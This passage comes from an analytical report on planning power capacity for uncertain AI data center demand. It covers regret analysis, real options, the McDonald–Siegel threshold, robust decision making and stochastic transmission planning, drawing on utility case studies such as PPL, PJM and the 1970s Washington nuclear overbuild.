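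The best choice also depends on whose losses the planner counts. With equal odds, 3 GW remains the cheapest plan as long as an unserved gigawatt costs between about $0.38 billion and $0.75 billion a year. A regulator who cares only about household bills might put the cost below that range and choose 1 GW. An AI company would put it far higher, because waiting a long time for power after buying the chips could cost it billions. If a shortage cost even $2 billion per gigawatt, the rule would require an 88 percent chance of having enough capacity, which means building 6 GW.

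The example treats every year alike, but the two errors last for different lengths of time. A shortage lasts until the utility can open more plants, which may take four years or more. Idle capacity can cost money for decades if ordinary growth is slow to fill it. The yearly figures also understate the harm of a very large loss, which can bankrupt a company.

### Regret, for when nobody agrees on the odds

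Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future, and calculating it doesn't require probabilities. If 6 GW turns out to be needed, the best plan costs $1.50 billion and building 3 GW costs $2.55 billion, so the regret of building 3 GW is $1.05 billion.

| Regret, $ billion a year | 1 GW needed | 3 GW needed | 6 GW needed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
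| Build 1 GW | 0 | 0.70 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Build 3 GW | 0.50 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Build 6 GW | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.25 |

A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret would again choose 3 GW. If the utility could build any amount, about 3.9 GW would lower the largest regret further, to about $0.73 billion.

Comparing plans by regret avoids arguments about probability, but it makes the choice of futures more important. Suppose someone adds a fourth future in which customers need 10 GW. The largest regret rises to $2.45 billion for building 3 GW and to $1.40 billion for building 6 GW. Building 6 GW becomes the best of the three plans, even though the planner never assigned a probability to the 10 GW future.

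### A model of a Midwestern utility

In August 2026, RMI's *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* applied similar reasoning to a more realistic case. It modeled a mid-sized Midwestern utility with many data centers in its pipeline, using public data from a real utility's plan. It compared a "gas-first" strategy, in which the utility builds enough gas plants to serve every data center, with the cheapest mix of all resources, as chosen by a capacity expansion model.

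| Scenario | Strategy | Load planned for | Load that arrives | Fixed costs, $ billion a year | Fuel and other variable costs, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas-first | High | High | 3.0–3.2 | 1.6–1.8 |
| 2 | Portfolio | High | High | 3.0–3.2 | 1.6–1.8 |
| 3 | Gas-first | High | Low | 3.0–3.2 | 0.9–1.2 |
| 4 | Portfolio | High | Low | 3.0–3.2 | 0.9–1.2 |
| 5 | Portfolio | Low | Low | 2.2 | 0.9–1.2 |

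When the expected load doesn't arrive, the utility burns less fuel but keeps nearly all its fixed costs. If it spreads those costs over all customers, the generation part of its rates is 19 percent higher under the portfolio, and 23 percent higher under gas-first, than if all the data centers had come. That adds $94 to $118 a year to an average household's bill. The portfolio costs $700 million a year more than the utility would have spent if it had forecast the lower load correctly.

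The portfolio cost $300 million a year less than the gas-first plan when all the load arrived and $400 million a year less when it did not. The $300 million saving was almost certain to favor the portfolio, because the model could select gas whenever gas was cheapest. The $400 million saving is more informative because neither plan was optimal for low demand.

In every optimized case, the model built by 2030 at least 696 MW of gas, 4,341 MW of solar, 327 MW of batteries, 250 MW of long-duration storage and 1,085 MW of demand flexibility (paying or helping customers to use less at peak times). A utility in this position could order those amounts before knowing how much power data centers will need.

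However, RMI estimated only the cost of overbuilding, not of underbuilding, which it says its model cannot represent well, so the study cannot show how much to build. RMI's mission is also to speed up the move to clean energy, and its findings favor solar and storage over gas. On the other hand, it left out transmission and distribution lines, whose fixed costs would make overbuilding more expensive.

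RMI justifies its focus by saying that utilities have overbuilt more often than they have underbuilt. RMI (2025) supports this for recent decades, finding that utilities' forecasts of peak demand from 2006 to 2023 were too high on average. But demand was mostly flat in those years, so any forecast of growth was likely to be too high.

### The overbuild of the 1970s

The best-known American overbuild began in the early 1970s, when many utilities expected electricity demand to keep rising quickly, as it had for a long time, and ordered large nuclear plants. When the oil shocks and recession slowed growth, utilities cancelled more than 120 reactors. Washington State's five reactors were the most expensive failure.

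Demand forecasts in the Pacific Northwest were partly circular. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from the region's dams, prepared forecasts for many small utilities. The utilities passed these to a regional committee, which added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a planning body that Congress created in 1980, calculates that the committee's forecasts were too high by 600 to 1,600 MW a year, or up to the output of one and a half reactors.

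Electricity demand grew by 4 percent a year instead of the expected 7 percent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). Over ten years, that difference leaves demand about a quarter below the forecast. The bank attributed the slower growth to the reactors themselves. Delays and overruns raised their estimated cost from $7 billion to $24 billion, and utilities passed the cost on to customers, who responded to the higher prices by using less electricity.

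A 1976 study for Seattle predicted that people would use less power as it became more expensive, and the city council voted that July not to take part in the fourth and fifth reactors. That month, 88 other utilities signed contracts to pay for the two plants whether or not they ever ran.

Those contracts did not protect the lenders. In 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign them, and bondholders eventually got back about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. Courts upheld separate contracts for the first three reactors, which Bonneville backed. Bonneville's customers paid $87 million in 2020 for the two that were never finished, and will be paying until 2044.

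The comparison with data centers holds in some ways. Forecasters are again extending a steep trend, and many again rely on the same list of proposed projects. Utilities also hear warnings of shortages that make waiting seem reckless.

Washington's experience overstates the risk of overbuilding today in some ways and understates it in others. Much of its loss came from construction costs and record interest rates, and would have been painful even if the forecast had been right. A gas plant takes about four years to build, so its owner has less time to run into trouble. Data centers are also less likely than households to cut back when power prices rise, because computing is worth far more to AI companies than the electricity it uses. But demand in the Northwest was still growing by 4 percent a year in the 1970s, which would have used up a modest surplus fairly quickly, while a utility that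 builds for ten campuses that never open has only slow ordinary growth to absorb the extra capacity.

### The case that overbuilding is unlikely

PPL owns utilities in Pennsylvania, Kentucky and Rhode Island. In November 2025 its chief executive, Vincent Sorgi, told investors that the "near-term risk of overbuilding generation simply does not exist." PPL's *Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) gives the reasons. Data center developers had signed agreements for 20.5 GW in Pennsylvania, and about 5 GW was under construction. PJM was already cutting utilities' load forecasts by up to 30 percent before using them.

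The agreements are weaker evidence than they sound. Some commit a developer only to pay for engineering and equipment, which Sorgi said could cost tens of millions of dollars. That is little compared with the cost of a 1 GW data center. Others require customers to pay for at least 80 percent of the load they forecast, but in Pennsylvania only until PPL recovers the cost of connecting them. These payments would not cover power plants that other companies build to serve the same load. PPL also had a joint venture to build generation for data centers, so it stood to gain if others accepted Sorgi's view.

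McKinsey estimates that the United States has about 40 GW of spare generation and 100 GW of committed new capacity, but will lose 50 to 75 GW to retirements and need about 120 GW for new demand by 2030. That leaves a gap of 30 to 55 GW. If data center demand falls short, McKinsey argues, new plants can replace old coal plants that are due to close. This argument is good for a power plant on a well-connected grid but weak for a line or substation that serves a single campus. The 30 GW gap would also disappear if demand growth fell short of McKinsey's forecast by a quarter, and the 55 GW gap would disappear if it fell short by a little under half. McKinsey also finds that utilities' pipelines are nine times as large as the demand it considers credible.

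*Risk of AI-driven, overbuilt infrastructure is real* (Kunkel and Wamsted, 2025) noted that two of the largest independent power producers had warned investors about overbuilding. These companies have no captive customers, so a surplus hurts them directly. But they also profit from scarcity, so they have a reason to discourage others from building.

Evidence from the year since Sorgi's remark supports both sides. PPL's advanced-stage projects in Pennsylvania reached 35.3 GW, rising for the eleventh quarter in a row (DiGangi, 2026, *PPL increases capital plan to $25B with proposed Kentucky gas plant*). PJM's July auction fell short, as he would have predicted. But RMI's *Planners have tools to manage large load forecast uncertainty* cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the data centers due by 2026 may not be open by the end of the year.

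PJM's attempt to fix its shortfall shows how quickly estimates of needed supply can change. It planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of new supply, with bidding to start on September 30, but postponed it after federal regulators objected to how the cost would be divided (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Utilities then lowered their large-load forecasts. By November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The new forecasts may also be wrong, but without the dispute over cost, PJM would have sought bids based on the old ones.

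After BNEF raised its forecast by 83 percent, Lindsey Short objected in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Wide Variations in Forecasts Raise Cost Concerns* (2026) that such a changeable number should not become "a decades-long obligation for customers." Utility executives have also adjusted to the changing forecasts. On earnings calls after the November elections, they talked less about their data center pipelines and more about affordability and other sources of growth, according to Lutz's *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (2026).

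Sorgi's claim about the near term was probably right, because a power plant ordered today can't open soon enough to create a surplus. The risk comes later, when the plants open. Kentucky regulators approved PPL's Mill Creek 6 gas unit shortly before he spoke, and the company does not expect it to open until 2031.

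## Paying to keep the choice open: real options

The utility in the invented example had to choose one size and keep it. In practice, a planner can often order some capacity now and pay a small sum for the right to add more later. Economists call this right a real option. It works like a stock option, which lets its holder buy shares at a set price but doesn't oblige them to, except that it applies to a physical investment, such as a power plant or a second building at a data center.

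### Why an investment must be worth more than it costs

The usual rule in business is to go ahead with a project if its future income, in today's money, is more than its cost. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that this rule can make companies invest far too early when they can postpone a project but can't undo it.

In an earlier draft, McDonald and Siegel (1982) gave the example of a government that wants to dig a canal through Everglades National Park. Digging would permanently damage the ecology, but the government can still dig later if it waits. Since it can dig the canal only once, it has to compare digging today with digging at every later date and with never digging.

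Suppose a power plant costs $1.00 billion and will be worth either $1.60 billion or $0.60 billion, with equal probability, and the utility will learn which within a year. On average the plant is worth $1.10 billion, so building today gains $0.10 billion. If the utility waits, it builds only after good news and gains $0.60 billion half the time, for an average of $0.30 billion. At 4 percent interest, that average is worth about $0.29 billion today, nearly three times the gain from building now.

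Waiting is valuable here because the utility expects news and could not recover its money after building. If it could sell the plant for what it paid, it would lose nothing by building today. If no news were coming, it would face the same choice a year later and have lost a year of income. But if the price of the plant rose 40 percent during the year, the average gain from waiting would fall to $0.10 billion, and waiting would lose its advantage.

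### The threshold formula

McDonald and Siegel calculated how valuable a project should be before a company invests. The version below uses the notation of the standard textbook, Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under uncertainty* (1994).

V* = I × β / (β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( ((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ² )

V is today's value of all the income the finished project would earn, and I is the cost of building it. The company should invest when V reaches V*. The interest rate is r. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income the company gives up while it waits, as a share of the project's value. The volatility, σ, measures how widely V swings in a year. The sensitivity, β, is the percentage by which the right to invest gains value when V rises by 1 percent.

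A company that waits until V reaches some level V* will then gain V* − I, but that gain lies in the future and may never come. McDonald and Siegel show that it is worth (V* − I) × (V/V*)^β today. Raising V* makes the gain larger but the wait longer, and the formula above gives the V* that maximizes this value.

If r and δ are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, r − δ is zero and σ² is 0.04. Then β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, and V* is twice the cost, so the utility should not start a $1 billion plant until it is worth $2 billion. If the plant is worth $1 billion today, building now would gain nothing, but the right to build it later is worth (2 − 1) × (½)² = $0.25 billion. At 40 percent volatility, β falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost.

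These volatilities are not extreme. McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the American stock market at 20 percent a year. The payout rate matters as much as volatility, and the table shows its effect at an interest rate of 4 percent.

| Volatility | Threshold with a 4% payout rate | Threshold with a 9% payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 times the cost | 1.1 times the cost |
| 20% | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
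| 40% | 3.7 times | 2.1 times |

A company that gives up a lot of income by waiting should therefore accept a much smaller margin. Rising construction costs also reduce the margin it should require. With a 4 percent payout rate and 20 percent volatility, an expected cost increase of 3 percent a year lowers the threshold from 2.0 to about 1.6 times the current cost.

### Options in data centers and power

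*Real Options*, a book on investment in telecommunications, points out that managers can often defer, expand, contract or abandon a project after they have begun planning it. They can also build in stages or design something with more than one use. AI companies and utilities buy all of these options, though they seldom call them options.

**Deferring.** A company that owns land with a grid connection can decide later whether to build. Microsoft paused plans for $1 billion of data centers in Licking County, Ohio, in April 2025 but kept the land. A place in a utility's queue also keeps the choice open, often at very low cost, which helps explain why developers file so many duplicate requests. The utility bears much of the cost because it has to plan for customers who may not come.

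A developer can build a data center in stages, putting up the shell first and ordering chips later. Computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost, so a company that has built everything else has committed only about a third of the money. A finished shell saves construction time later but is of little use without electricity. In late 2025, the developers Digital Realty and Stack Infrastructure each had an empty building in Santa Clara, California, because the city's utility could not yet supply enough power.

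**Reserving turbines.** Two Kentucky utilities owned by PPL agreed to pay GE Vernova $25 million to reserve a turbine for a plant due in 2030, according to *The New Reality of Power Generation* (2025), a study by GridLab, a nonprofit that advises on grid engineering. The utilities estimated that the 645 MW plant would cost $1.38 billion, so the fee was less than 2 percent of the estimated cost, or about $39 per kilowatt of capacity.

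Maritime Electric's *Slot Reservation Agreement* shows the terms of such an option. Maritime Electric, a utility on Prince Edward Island in Canada, filed an unsigned copy with its regulator. It would pay the manufacturer ProEnergy US$6.24 million to hold two 50 MW turbines until June 15, 2026. If the utility then bought them, the payment would count toward the price. If it backed out, or the two sides failed to sign a final contract in time, it would lose the payment and owe the same amount again, for a total of US$12.48 million, or about US$125 per kilowatt.

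The payment buys a weaker right than a stock option. ProEnergy can also back out by returning the payment, and it does not guarantee a delivery date until the final contract. The agreement fixes the price, with exceptions that include new taxes and tariffs. It also bars the utility from negotiating with other turbine makers in the meantime.

Maritime Electric still had reasons to pay. Its *Supplemental Filing* (2025) estimates that these turbines could run by 2028, compared with 2030 or later for the alternatives. The estimated cost of a 50 MW turbine also rose 16 percent in the five months after the utility's first application.

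**Expanding.** The turbines would stand at Maritime Electric's Charlottetown power station, which already has fuel and water treatment equipment and an almost identical turbine. A utility that leaves room at a site, and builds fuel lines or substations slightly larger than it needs at first, can add a unit faster and with fewer permits than on empty land.

**Switching use.** The proposed turbines can burn natural gas or diesel. Each also has a clutch that lets the generator steady the grid's voltage while the turbine is off, so the equipment would still have some use in a year when no one needed its energy. Data center sites can also change use. In 2024, the bitcoin mining company Core Scientific began converting some of its sites to house AI chips for the cloud company CoreWeave. The sites were valuable mainly because they already had power.

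**Abandoning.** In October 2025 the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2025) approved PPL's request to build two 645 MW gas units, one of them the plant with the reserved turbine. It also opened a separate case to monitor the construction and cost of one of the units in case data center demand did not materialize, News From The States reports. Monitoring gives the commission a chance to step in before the utility has spent the whole budget. Some parties had wanted the commission to refuse or delay the units until data centers made financial commitments, which PPL executive Lonnie Bellar opposed. A settlement also keeps a 297 MW coal unit running until a new gas unit is ready, according to Utility Dive.

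The right to abandon a half-built plant is worth more when the owner learns something by building it. In an analysis of 1980s nuclear plants, Pindyck separated two kinds of cost uncertainty. A builder learns how much labor and material a plant needs only by building it, which is a reason to start with a small stage. Wages and material prices change whether or not anyone builds, so uncertainty about them is a reason to wait.

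### A staged plan for the example utility

The example utility will need 1, 3 or 6 GW. When each was equally likely, its best fixed plan was to build 3 GW, at an average cost of $1.35 billion a year.

Suppose the utility can instead build 1 GW and hold options on another 5 GW, with each gigawatt of options costing $0.03 billion a year. Each gigawatt added by exercising an option costs $0.30 billion a year, a fifth more than capacity ordered at the start. A gigawatt of shortage costs $0.60 billion, so once the utility learns how much customers need, it would always exercise the options required to meet that need.

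| Yearly cost, $ billion | 1 GW needed | 3 GW needed | 6 GW needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gigawatt | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Option fees on 5 GW | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Capacity added later | 0 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| **Staged plan** | **0.40** | **1.00** | **1.90** | **1.10** |
| Build 3 GW at the start | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.55 | 1.35 |

The staged plan saves $0.25 billion a year on average, although it costs more than the fixed plan if customers need exactly 3 GW. It also does well when the plans are compared without probabilities. Its largest regret, which occurs when customers need 6 GW, is $0.40 billion, compared with $1.05 billion for building 3 GW.

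Without the fees, the staged plan would cost $0.95 billion on average. The utility could therefore pay up to $0.40 billion for all five options, or $0.08 billion per gigawatt, before the fixed plan became cheaper. But if the fee rose above $0.05 billion per gigawatt, the utility would do better to build 3 GW at the start and hold options on only the other 3 GW.

The utility can apply the same reasoning to each gigawatt, using the probability *p* that customers will need it. Building the gigawatt now costs $0.25 billion. An option costs $0.03 billion, plus $0.30 billion if customers need the gigawatt, for an average of 0.03 + 0.30*p* billion dollars. Doing nothing costs an average of 0.60*p* billion dollars. The utility should therefore build when *p* is above about 0.73, hold an option when *p* is between 0.10 and 0.73, and do nothing when *p* is below 0.10.

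Without options, the cutoff for building was 0.42, so a utility that put *p* at 0.70 would favor building and a consumer advocate who put it at 0.30 would oppose it. Both would choose to hold an option if one were available.

### When new supply lowers its owner's price

The threshold formula assumes that the company can't affect a project's value. But a power plant that sells into a market lowers the price of electricity, including the price its owner earns on other plants. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) builds this effect into a model of the Texas grid.

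At the starting price of $30 per megawatt-hour, ordinary customers want 55 GW and data centers want 8 GW. Ordinary customers' demand grows by 3 percent a year. New data centers of 225 MW arrive at random times, about 26 a year, adding around 6 GW annually. Both groups use less as the price rises, but data centers cut back more slowly. Ordinary customers would stop buying at $70 and data centers at $150. The price settles where demand equals supply.

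An investor decides at each moment how hard to work on new plants. More effort makes a plant more likely to open soon, but the cost of effort rises faster than the effort itself. The researchers work backward from the end of the sixth year to calculate how much one more plant would add to the investor's discounted revenue at every level of supply and demand. The investor makes an effort only when that amount exceeds the cost of getting started.

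As plants open, the investor's effort falls toward zero even though data centers keep arriving. The average price still rises to between $46 and $49 after six years.

Under the model's demand curves, adding a gigawatt of supply at the start lowers the price by about $0.66 per megawatt-hour. The new gigawatt earns about $29,000 an hour, but the lower price cuts the investor's revenue from the 63 GW already running by about $42,000 an hour.

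This result depends heavily on assuming that one investor owns every plant. By the same arithmetic, a company that owns 1 GW would gain $29,000 an hour by adding a second and lose less than $700 an hour on the first, so it would build. The researchers leave competition between owners to later work. They also give plants no value after six years, although a gas plant can run for decades, so the investor has little reason to build in the later years. In a simpler version of the model, plants open at about the rate they did in Texas from 2015 to 2025, regardless of the effect on profits, and the average price in 2031 is only $33.

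The effect is probably much weaker in a real market than in this model, but it should matter to companies with large fleets. A planner who expects high prices to bring enough new supply should check who owns the sites and turbine reservations, because a large owner may hold them without building. A regulated utility has less reason to hold back, since it recovers its costs through customers' rates.

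### Where the method breaks down

The threshold formula requires an estimate of volatility, and no one has a reliable one for AI demand. An oil company can estimate volatility from decades of oil prices, but a utility planning for data centers has only a few years of unusual growth to use. Assuming volatility of 40 percent rather than 20 percent nearly doubles the utility's threshold.

A planner might estimate volatility from changes in forecasts, but two revisions are too few to distinguish random swings from steady growth. BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2035 twice in fifteen months, by 36 percent and then by 83 percent. If those revisions were random swings around a flat trend, volatility would be about 60 percent a year, and under the formula the utility would wait until a project was worth more than six times its cost, which hardly any project would be. But both revisions were upward,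 so they could equally be evidence of steady growth, which would call for a different calculation.

The formula also assumes that a project's value changes smoothly, following a pattern called geometric Brownian motion. McDonald and Siegel call this assumption "crucial". AI demand is more likely to jump, for example when lenders pull back or a new model makes agents useful. McDonald and Siegel did solve one case with jumps, in which the project's value can suddenly fall to zero. A 5 percent yearly chance of such a collapse lowers the threshold in the 20 percent volatility example from 2.0 to about 1.6 times the cost. The threshold falls because a collapse also destroys the option, which makes waiting less valuable. The planner would still have to include the risk of collapse when estimating the project's value.

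An upward jump is a bigger problem for utilities. The formula assumes that a project is finished as soon as the company pays for it, but a utility that waits for proof of demand before ordering a gas plant may face years of shortage.

The staged plan has the same weakness, because the figures in its table hold only if optioned capacity opens when customers need it. While that capacity is late, each missing gigawatt costs the utility $0.60 billion a year instead of $0.30 billion. The plan loses its advantage if the capacity is late for more than about 36 percent of the period, or about 3.6 years out of ten.

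Waiting can also raise the price. According to GridLab, efficient combined-cycle gas plants that were due to open in 2026 and 2027 cost $1,116 to $1,427 per kilowatt, while recent ones routinely cost $2,000 or more. At PPL's Mill Creek station in Kentucky, a 640 MW unit due in 2027 costs $1,427 per kilowatt, and a 645 MW unit due in 2031 is estimated to cost $2,194, or 54 percent more. Four years of ordinary inflation would explain only a small part of the increase.

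The example utility's staged plan remains cheaper than the fixed plan unless the cost of later capacity rises by more than about 36 percent, from $0.30 billion to about $0.41 billion. An increase like the one at Mill Creek would eliminate the saving. An option that reserves a place in the queue without fixing the price therefore gives only partial protection.

Georgia Power gained by not waiting to order turbines. It ordered three, totaling 1.3 GW, around the time of its 2023 plan, just before delivery times began to lengthen, Utility Dive reports. It expected all three to be running by 2027, years before a turbine ordered now would arrive. But a utility could not have counted on this gain, because as recently as 2022 the industry expected turbine prices to fall by 5 to 10 percent, GridLab notes. For AI companies, waiting is also less valuable because a rival that builds first can take customers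 in the meantime.

An option helps only if its holder learns what it needs to know before the option expires. Steady growth and the late surge, two of the futures in the earlier forecasting example, look the same in 2030. Maritime Electric's turbine reservation would have lasted less than ten months. A utility with a similar reservation in 2030 would have to buy the turbines or give them up before it could tell from its load which future it was in.

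## Choosing a plan that holds up across many futures

A utility that can build now, hold options or wait has to compare many possible plans without knowing which future to expect. Utilities usually compare them with a capacity expansion model, which finds the cheapest set of power plants and lines for an assumed level of demand. They run the model once for each scenario and look for what the resulting plans have in common. This can miss the best plan, no matter how many scenarios they add.

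### What one run per scenario misses

Suppose the example utility, whose customers will need 1, 3 or 6 GW, runs such a model once for each level of demand. For 3 GW, the cheapest plan is to build all 3 GW at once, for $0.25 billion a year per gigawatt. An option on the same gigawatt would cost $0.03 billion to hold and $0.30 billion to exercise, so a planner who knew the future would never buy one. The same is true for 1 GW and 6 GW, so none of the runs produces the staged plan, which builds 1 GW and holds options on another 5 GW. Yet the staged plan has a lower average cost and a lower maximum regret than building 1, 3 or 6 GW.

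Each model run treats the future as known, so it misses the value of flexibility, which is worth paying for only when the future is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Grid Planning in the Real World* (Mantegna, Dimanchev et al., 2026) argues that utilities probably overlook good investments for this reason. The better plan may be to delay a large decision until the planner knows more, or to spend a little early on something flexible, such as a stronger transmission line, that would be useful in many futures.

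Planners can start by ordering whatever appears in every run, as RMI suggested for the resources common to all its cases. Mantegna and colleagues report that MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, use similar methods. In the example, all three runs include at least 1 GW, so the utility can safely order that gigawatt. But it can't determine by comparing the runs whether to buy options on the other 5 GW.

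Small sets of scenarios also leave out combinations of conditions. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) criticizes the common practice of changing one assumption at a time because it misses compounding effects. For example, a utility might cope with either high demand or late turbines, but not both at once.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues proposed that the parties start with some plans, try each one in hundreds to millions of futures, and look for the conditions under which it fails. This reverses the usual order, in which the parties agree on a forecast and then find the best plan for it. A robust plan does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in most of those futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

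The researchers demonstrated the method on a much larger problem than a utility faces. Governments had to decide how much to cut pollution over the next ten years without knowing how fast economies would grow, how much damage the environment could absorb or what the cuts would cost.

They first framed the decision by listing the uncertainties governments can't control, the actions governments can take and the measures of success, then linked these with a simple computer model. For the example utility, the uncertainties are how much customers will need, what later capacity will cost and how late it will arrive. The actions are building and buying options, the measure is regret, and the model is the arithmetic used so far.

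The researchers simulated each plan in many futures. No fixed level of effort did well in all of them, since mild policies failed when the environment was fragile and drastic ones wasted money when it was not. A firm pollution target looked better. They then used a computer to search for the futures where the target did worst, starting from 500 random points. The target could fail badly when the cost of cutting pollution in poorer countries was more than about three times its past level.

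Based on that finding, they added a safety valve that relaxed the target if the cost went above 1 percent of economic output. The new plan had low regret in 2,227 of the 2,278 futures they tested.

When a plan fails in thousands of runs, analysts use scenario discovery to find a short description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes. One common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off the edge of one variable's range, such as the lowest 5 percent of demand. Each time, it removes the slice that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. The result is a rule that people can discuss, such as "demand above 5 GW and equipment more than three years late".

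Someone has to decide what counts as failure, and a household would set the limit differently from an AI company. *Climate-aware decision-making*, a review of what electricity planners can learn from decision science, lists both robustness and the involvement of many parties as relevant to this kind of planning.

### Testing the staged plan

Suppose the parties agree that a plan fails if its regret exceeds $1 billion a year. The staged plan's largest regret was $0.40 billion, but that figure was based on later capacity arriving on time at the expected price of $0.30 billion per gigawatt.

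When customers need only 1 or 3 GW, the staged plan never fails, even if the optioned capacity never arrives. When they need 6 GW, it fails once each added gigawatt ends up costing more than $0.42 billion a year. Any of these would bring the cost to that point:

- a 40 percent price increase
- capacity that is late for four years out of ten
- a 20 percent price increase together with a delay of two and a half years

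An increase like the one at Mill Creek would be more than enough. High demand and equipment problems are also likely to come together, because a boom in data centers fills turbine makers' order books. The staged plan therefore fails in a boom when other buyers are ordering too.

Building more at the start is an obvious improvement. The table adds a plan that builds 3 GW now and holds options on the other 3 GW. It also adds a future in which later capacity costs $0.45 billion per gigawatt, either because prices rise by half or because the capacity is late for half the period.

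| Regret, $ billion a year | 1 GW needed | 3 GW needed | 6 GW needed | 6 GW needed, later capacity late or costly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build 3 GW | 0.50 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Build 6 GW | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Build 1 GW, options on 5 GW | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Build 3 GW, options on 3 GW | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The new plan costs an average of $1.14 billion a year if the three levels of demand are equally likely and nothing goes wrong with the equipment. That is $0.04 billion more than the original staged plan, but the new plan's maximum regret is 40 percent lower. Building about 3.9 GW outright has the lowest maximum regret of any fixed size. At $0.73 billion, that regret is nearly as low as the new plan's, but building 3.9 GW costs about $0.25 billion a year more on average.

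### How likely would the bad futures have to be?

Probabilities come back at the end of the process, in a more limited role. Lempert and colleagues calculated how likely the 51 futures in which their plan failed would have to be before another plan became the better choice. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any future outside that group. Lempert and colleagues did not estimate how likely the 51 futures actually were.

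There are 51 of these futures, so at ten times the weight they would have a combined probability of about 19 percent, which some people might well believe. When the researchers allowed for an unexpected advance in technology, the multiple fell to five and the combined probability to about 12 percent. Planners who use this step should work out both the multiple and the combined probability, because the multiple alone can make these futures sound remote.

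For the example utility, building 6 GW beats the original staged plan on average only if the chance of needing 6 GW is above two thirds, assuming the remaining probability is split evenly between 1 and 3 GW. The parties therefore only need to ask whether anyone believes 6 GW is that likely, rather than agree on the odds.

In the earlier example, the utility put the chance at 70 percent and a consumer advocate put it at 30 percent. At 70 percent, building 6 GW saves only $0.04 billion a year compared with the staged plan, while at 30 percent it costs $0.44 billion a year more. The utility would therefore give up very little by agreeing to the staged plan.

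If later capacity is late or costly, the threshold is much lower, and building 6 GW beats the original staged plan once the chance of needing it passes 36 percent. For the plan that starts with 3 GW, the threshold is 73 percent if the equipment arrives as planned and 49 percent if it doesn't. At the planned price, both parties would prefer this plan to the fixed size each had favored. The utility expects it to cost $1.47 billion a year, compared with $1.50 billion for building 6 GW, and the advocate expects $1.11 billion, compared with $1.29 billion for building 3 GW.

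### Stochastic planning

Stochastic planning uses probabilities from the start. The planner lists the possible futures, gives each a probability and looks for the plan with the lowest average cost:

choose x to minimize C(x) + Σₛ πₛ Qₛ(x)

Here x is what the utility builds now and C(x) is its yearly cost. For each future s, πₛ is its probability and Qₛ(x) is the cost of coping if it arrives, including any shortage. Because the planner must choose one x for all the futures, the model's solution can be a plan that isn't the best for any single future. If the futures are equally likely and equipment arrives as planned, the solution would be the original staged plan from the table.

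In practice, planners decide more than once, which makes the calculation much larger. Xie and colleagues explain that a model with several decision dates needs a tree of possible futures, with a separate set of decisions at every point in the tree. If demand can take three paths after each of four dates, the tree has 121 points, and a model of a real grid may need millions of variables at each one.

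Dong, Talkington and Xie (2026) tested the approach on data centers in *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty*. They used a simplified 21-point network representing the Mid-Atlantic grid and placed a possible 3,000 MW data center at each of seven points. Each project either opens at full size or doesn't open, which gives 128 possible combinations. The planner must decide how much to strengthen existing lines before knowing which projects will open.

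The study compared three approaches: strengthening the grid for all seven projects, dropping projects whose probability is below some cutoff and building for the rest, and using stochastic planning. Dropping projects resembles how utilities screen their pipelines. The New Jersey utility PSE&G, for example, judges each project's chances based on site control, the difficulty of construction and the availability of equipment.

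In one case, five projects have an 80 percent chance of opening and two have a 10 percent chance. Strengthening the grid for all seven costs $43.6 million a year and prevents any shortage. Dropping the two unlikely projects cuts the cost to $3.3 million, but if one of them opens alongside the five, customers go without 121,198 megawatt-hours in a year. At the study's value of $10,000 per megawatt-hour, that shortage costs $1.2 billion. The stochastic plan costs $18.5 million and reduces the same shortage to 5,555 megawatt-hours.

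The researchers then repeated the comparison for 397 sets of probabilities. They also paired each set with every other, giving 157,212 cases, to test what happens when the planner uses the wrong set. The table shows the averages.

| Plan | Spending on lines, $ million a year | Unserved energy, MWh a year | Total cost, $ million a year | Total cost with wrong probabilities, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
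| Stochastic | 26.4 | 474 | 31.1 | 37.2 |
| Build for all projects | 43.6 | 0 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Drop projects below 30% | 28.3 | 4,442 | 72.7 | 217.5 |
| Drop projects below 50% | 16.5 | 20,317 | 219.7 | 446.6 |
| Drop projects below 80% | 7.6 | 49,158 | 499.1 | 701.4 |

When the probabilities are right, the stochastic plan must be cheapest on average, because the comparison uses the same total cost that the model minimizes. A planner who drops only the projects with less than a 30 percent chance of opening spends more on lines than the stochastic planner and still leaves nine times as much energy unserved. That planner spends everything on the likely projects and skips the cheap reinforcements that would help if an unlikely one opened.

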